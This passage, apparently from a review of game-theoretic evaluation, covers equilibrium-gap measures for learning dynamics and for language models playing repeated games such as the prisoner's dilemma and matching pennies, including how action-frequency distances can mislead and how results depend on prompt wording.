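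φᵢ(a) − xᵢ(a) · (the sum of φᵢ(b) over all actions b),

where φᵢ(a) is again the amount by which action a would beat the player's current payoff, or zero if it would not.

Nash's map changes each probability by this amount divided by 1 plus the sum. The speed of these dynamics is therefore a fixed-point residue of Nash's map, up to that factor, so play can stop only at a Nash equilibrium.

Without noise, the gap also shrinks at a guaranteed rate. Let Γ be half the sum of φᵢ(a)² over both players and all their actions. Zhang and Stella use an identity which implies that Γ falls at a rate of at least 2Γ^(3/2), so Γ is at most 1/t² after time t. No player can gain more than √(2Γ), which is therefore at most about 1.41/t. With noisy payoffs, they prove only that Γ falls to a level that depends on the amount of noise.

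The main experiments changed the payoffs during learning. In rock-paper-scissors, the stakes in the three matchups (rock against paper, paper against scissors, scissors against rock) went from (12, 1, 1) to (6.5, 6.5, 1) and then to (1, 12, 1). Each stage lasted 2,500 or 1,250 steps, and the changes were either sudden or gradual. The measure of progress was the total gap, also called NashConv.

A change in payoffs raises the gap even if neither player changes strategy. At the first equilibrium, both players choose scissors 86% of the time and rock and paper 7% each. When the stakes change, the equilibrium moves to 46% rock, 7% paper and 46% scissors. Players who kept their old strategies could now each gain 0.39 by switching, so the total gap jumps from 0 to 0.79. Checking for movement just before the change would not have revealed a problem.

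The Brown–von Neumann–Nash learner returned to a low total gap after every change. The regularised learner adapted more slowly and was unstable after each change, because its reference strategy and regularisation strength suited the old game. No single setting worked well for all the changes. In Kuhn poker, where the bet size changed from 1 to 2, then −2, then 6, regularised Nash dynamics oscillated, while the neural-network version of the new method had a consistently lower total gap.

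The new method's advantage was smaller in games with fixed payoffs than in games with changing payoffs. With fixed payoffs, it usually reached a low gap sooner, but the regularised method sometimes ended with a lower one.

### Language models and the frequencies of their actions

In a game, a language model receives the rules and the record of past rounds as text and chooses its next action. Its weights usually stay fixed, so any learning happens through this record.

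In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models from 2024 play two-player games for 50 rounds. They measured the straight-line distance between the players' action frequencies and the nearest exact equilibrium of the one-round game. The largest possible distance is 2 in a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and pays 5 to a lone defector and 0 to the cooperator.

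When asked to choose an action without reasoning first, the three larger models cooperated in every round of every run. Their play was perfectly stable, but its distance from the one-round equilibrium was 2.00, the largest possible. The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, defected in about 98% of rounds and had a distance of 0.04.

The researchers also generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral action names. Play ended within 0.1 of an exact equilibrium in 42% of the games for Qwen2.5-72B, 17% for Qwen2.5-32B, 8% for Llama-3-8B and none for Llama-3-70B. In the 12 games whose only equilibrium is mixed, no model came near it.

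Lekeas and Stamatopoulos warn that a small distance means only that the frequencies resemble an equilibrium. Their clearest case is matching pennies with payoffs of +1 and −1. When the three larger models always chose their most likely answer, both players alternated between heads and tails in step. Each player showed heads half the time, so the distance was 0.000, but player 1 won every round. Player 2 could have won every round by showing the other side.

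Frequencies leave out the order of play. A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history, while the frequencies record only how often each action was played in one history. With two players and two actions each, there are 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹, possible histories before round 50. The table compares four ways of playing 50 rounds. The last column gives the most that one player could gain per round if the other's actions or probabilities stayed the same. The battle of the sexes is the earlier choice between opera and football, with the same payoffs.

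| Game and play | Distance from frequencies | Possible gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, alternating in step | 0 | 2 |
| Matching pennies, two fair coins | About 0.125 on average | 0 |
| Battle of the sexes, alternating out of step | 0.333 | 1.5 |
| Battle of the sexes, taking turns | 0.333 | 0 |

The case in the third row also occurred in the experiments. Two copies of Qwen2.5-32B alternated out of step, failed to coordinate in all 50 rounds and earned nothing. Players who took turns, as in the earlier example, would have the same frequencies and distance but no gap in any round.

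The second row shows that chance alone produces a distance. Over 50 rounds, two players who toss fair coins would be within 0.1 of the equilibrium only about 38% of the time. They would need about 7,800 rounds to bring the average distance down to 0.01. So after 50 rounds, a distance of exactly zero is a reason to look for a pattern, and a threshold of 0.1 is too strict for games whose equilibrium is an even mixture.

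Measuring regret would have shown that the alternating players were not at equilibrium. Player 2 loses 1 per round but would have averaged 0 by always showing heads, so player 2's average regret is 1. Regret can be computed from the same record of actions, but it captures only half of the 2 per round that player 2 could gain, because it compares play only with repeating a single action.

### Which game and which prompt?

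A large distance can be just as misleading. The larger models cooperated with each other, but when they played Llama-3-8B, which defects, they soon defected too. The distances in those pairings suggest that the larger models cooperated in only two or three of the 50 rounds. A player who defected against such a model throughout would earn about 60 points, compared with 150 for mutual cooperation. Defecting only in the last two or three rounds would gain 4 to 6 points, or about 0.1 per round. If the models respond as quickly at the end of the game as at the start, mutual cooperation is therefore close to an equilibrium of the 50-round game, although a player could gain 2 by defecting in a one-round game.

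The wording of the prompt matters as much as the payoffs. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", the three larger models' cooperation rate fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. When they kept the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" but presented the game as a neutral task, Llama-3-8B's cooperation rate rose from 2% to 100% with the model always giving its most likely answer. A gap measured for a language model therefore applies only to that model with that prompt.

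The prompts can also give away the answer, as those for the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies did by naming the equilibrium. Removing this hint from the prisoner's dilemma prompt hardly changed the results, but the researchers did not report the same test for matching pennies.

### A theory of play along the realised path

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gives conditions under which players who learn about each other's strategies approach equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. Each player starts with a list of strategies the other might be following and updates their probabilities after every round. The player then picks one strategy at random according to these probabilities and plays a best response to it. The list must include the strategy the other player is actually following, and the evidence must eventually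 rule out every strategy on the list that calls for a different response.

According to the theorem, for every ε, the players' continuing play is eventually within ε of the play produced by some ε-Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The distance compares probabilities of future play and gives the round t ahead a weight of 1/2ᵗ, so two kinds of play that agree for the next seven rounds and differ completely afterwards are less than 0.01 apart. The theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

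It covers only what happens along the path that play actually takes. The players need not correctly predict what would happen after a deviation that never occurs, so their strategies may differ from those of the nearby equilibrium.

The theorem also excludes some games with no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies with payoffs of 0 and 1, a player who commits to one side earns 0 against an opponent who responds to it, but can secure ½ by mixing. The theorem rules out games, such as this one and rock-paper-scissors, where every player does worse by committing to one action than by mixing.

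Kang tested the method on Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, with 20 runs per game. The score was the share of rounds 190 to 200 in which the players' joint action matched either a one-round equilibrium or a chosen cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. The model scored 100% in all five games, both with the full method and with a simpler prompt that asked it to predict the other player's next move and respond to it. Without either, it scored 100% in four games and 0% in the fifth, a market where a seller chooses the quality and a buyer decides whether to buy.

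This score is easy to achieve, since random play would score 50% in four of the five games, where each player has two actions and two of the four joint actions count. The methods' scores differed much more when only the cooperative equilibrium counted and the prompt told the model to expect it. In that test, the full method scored between 99.5% and 100%, and the other two scored 0% in every game. When the players had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, the full method scored between 73% and 79%, and the others scored at most 15%.

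Even the stricter score does not measure the epsilon-Nash gap. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and a lone defector gets 5. Two models that cooperated unconditionally would score 100%, yet either could gain 2 per round by defecting. To distinguish them from players who would retaliate, an experiment has to force a deviation, like the price cut imposed on the pricing agents, or train an exploiter against the frozen model.
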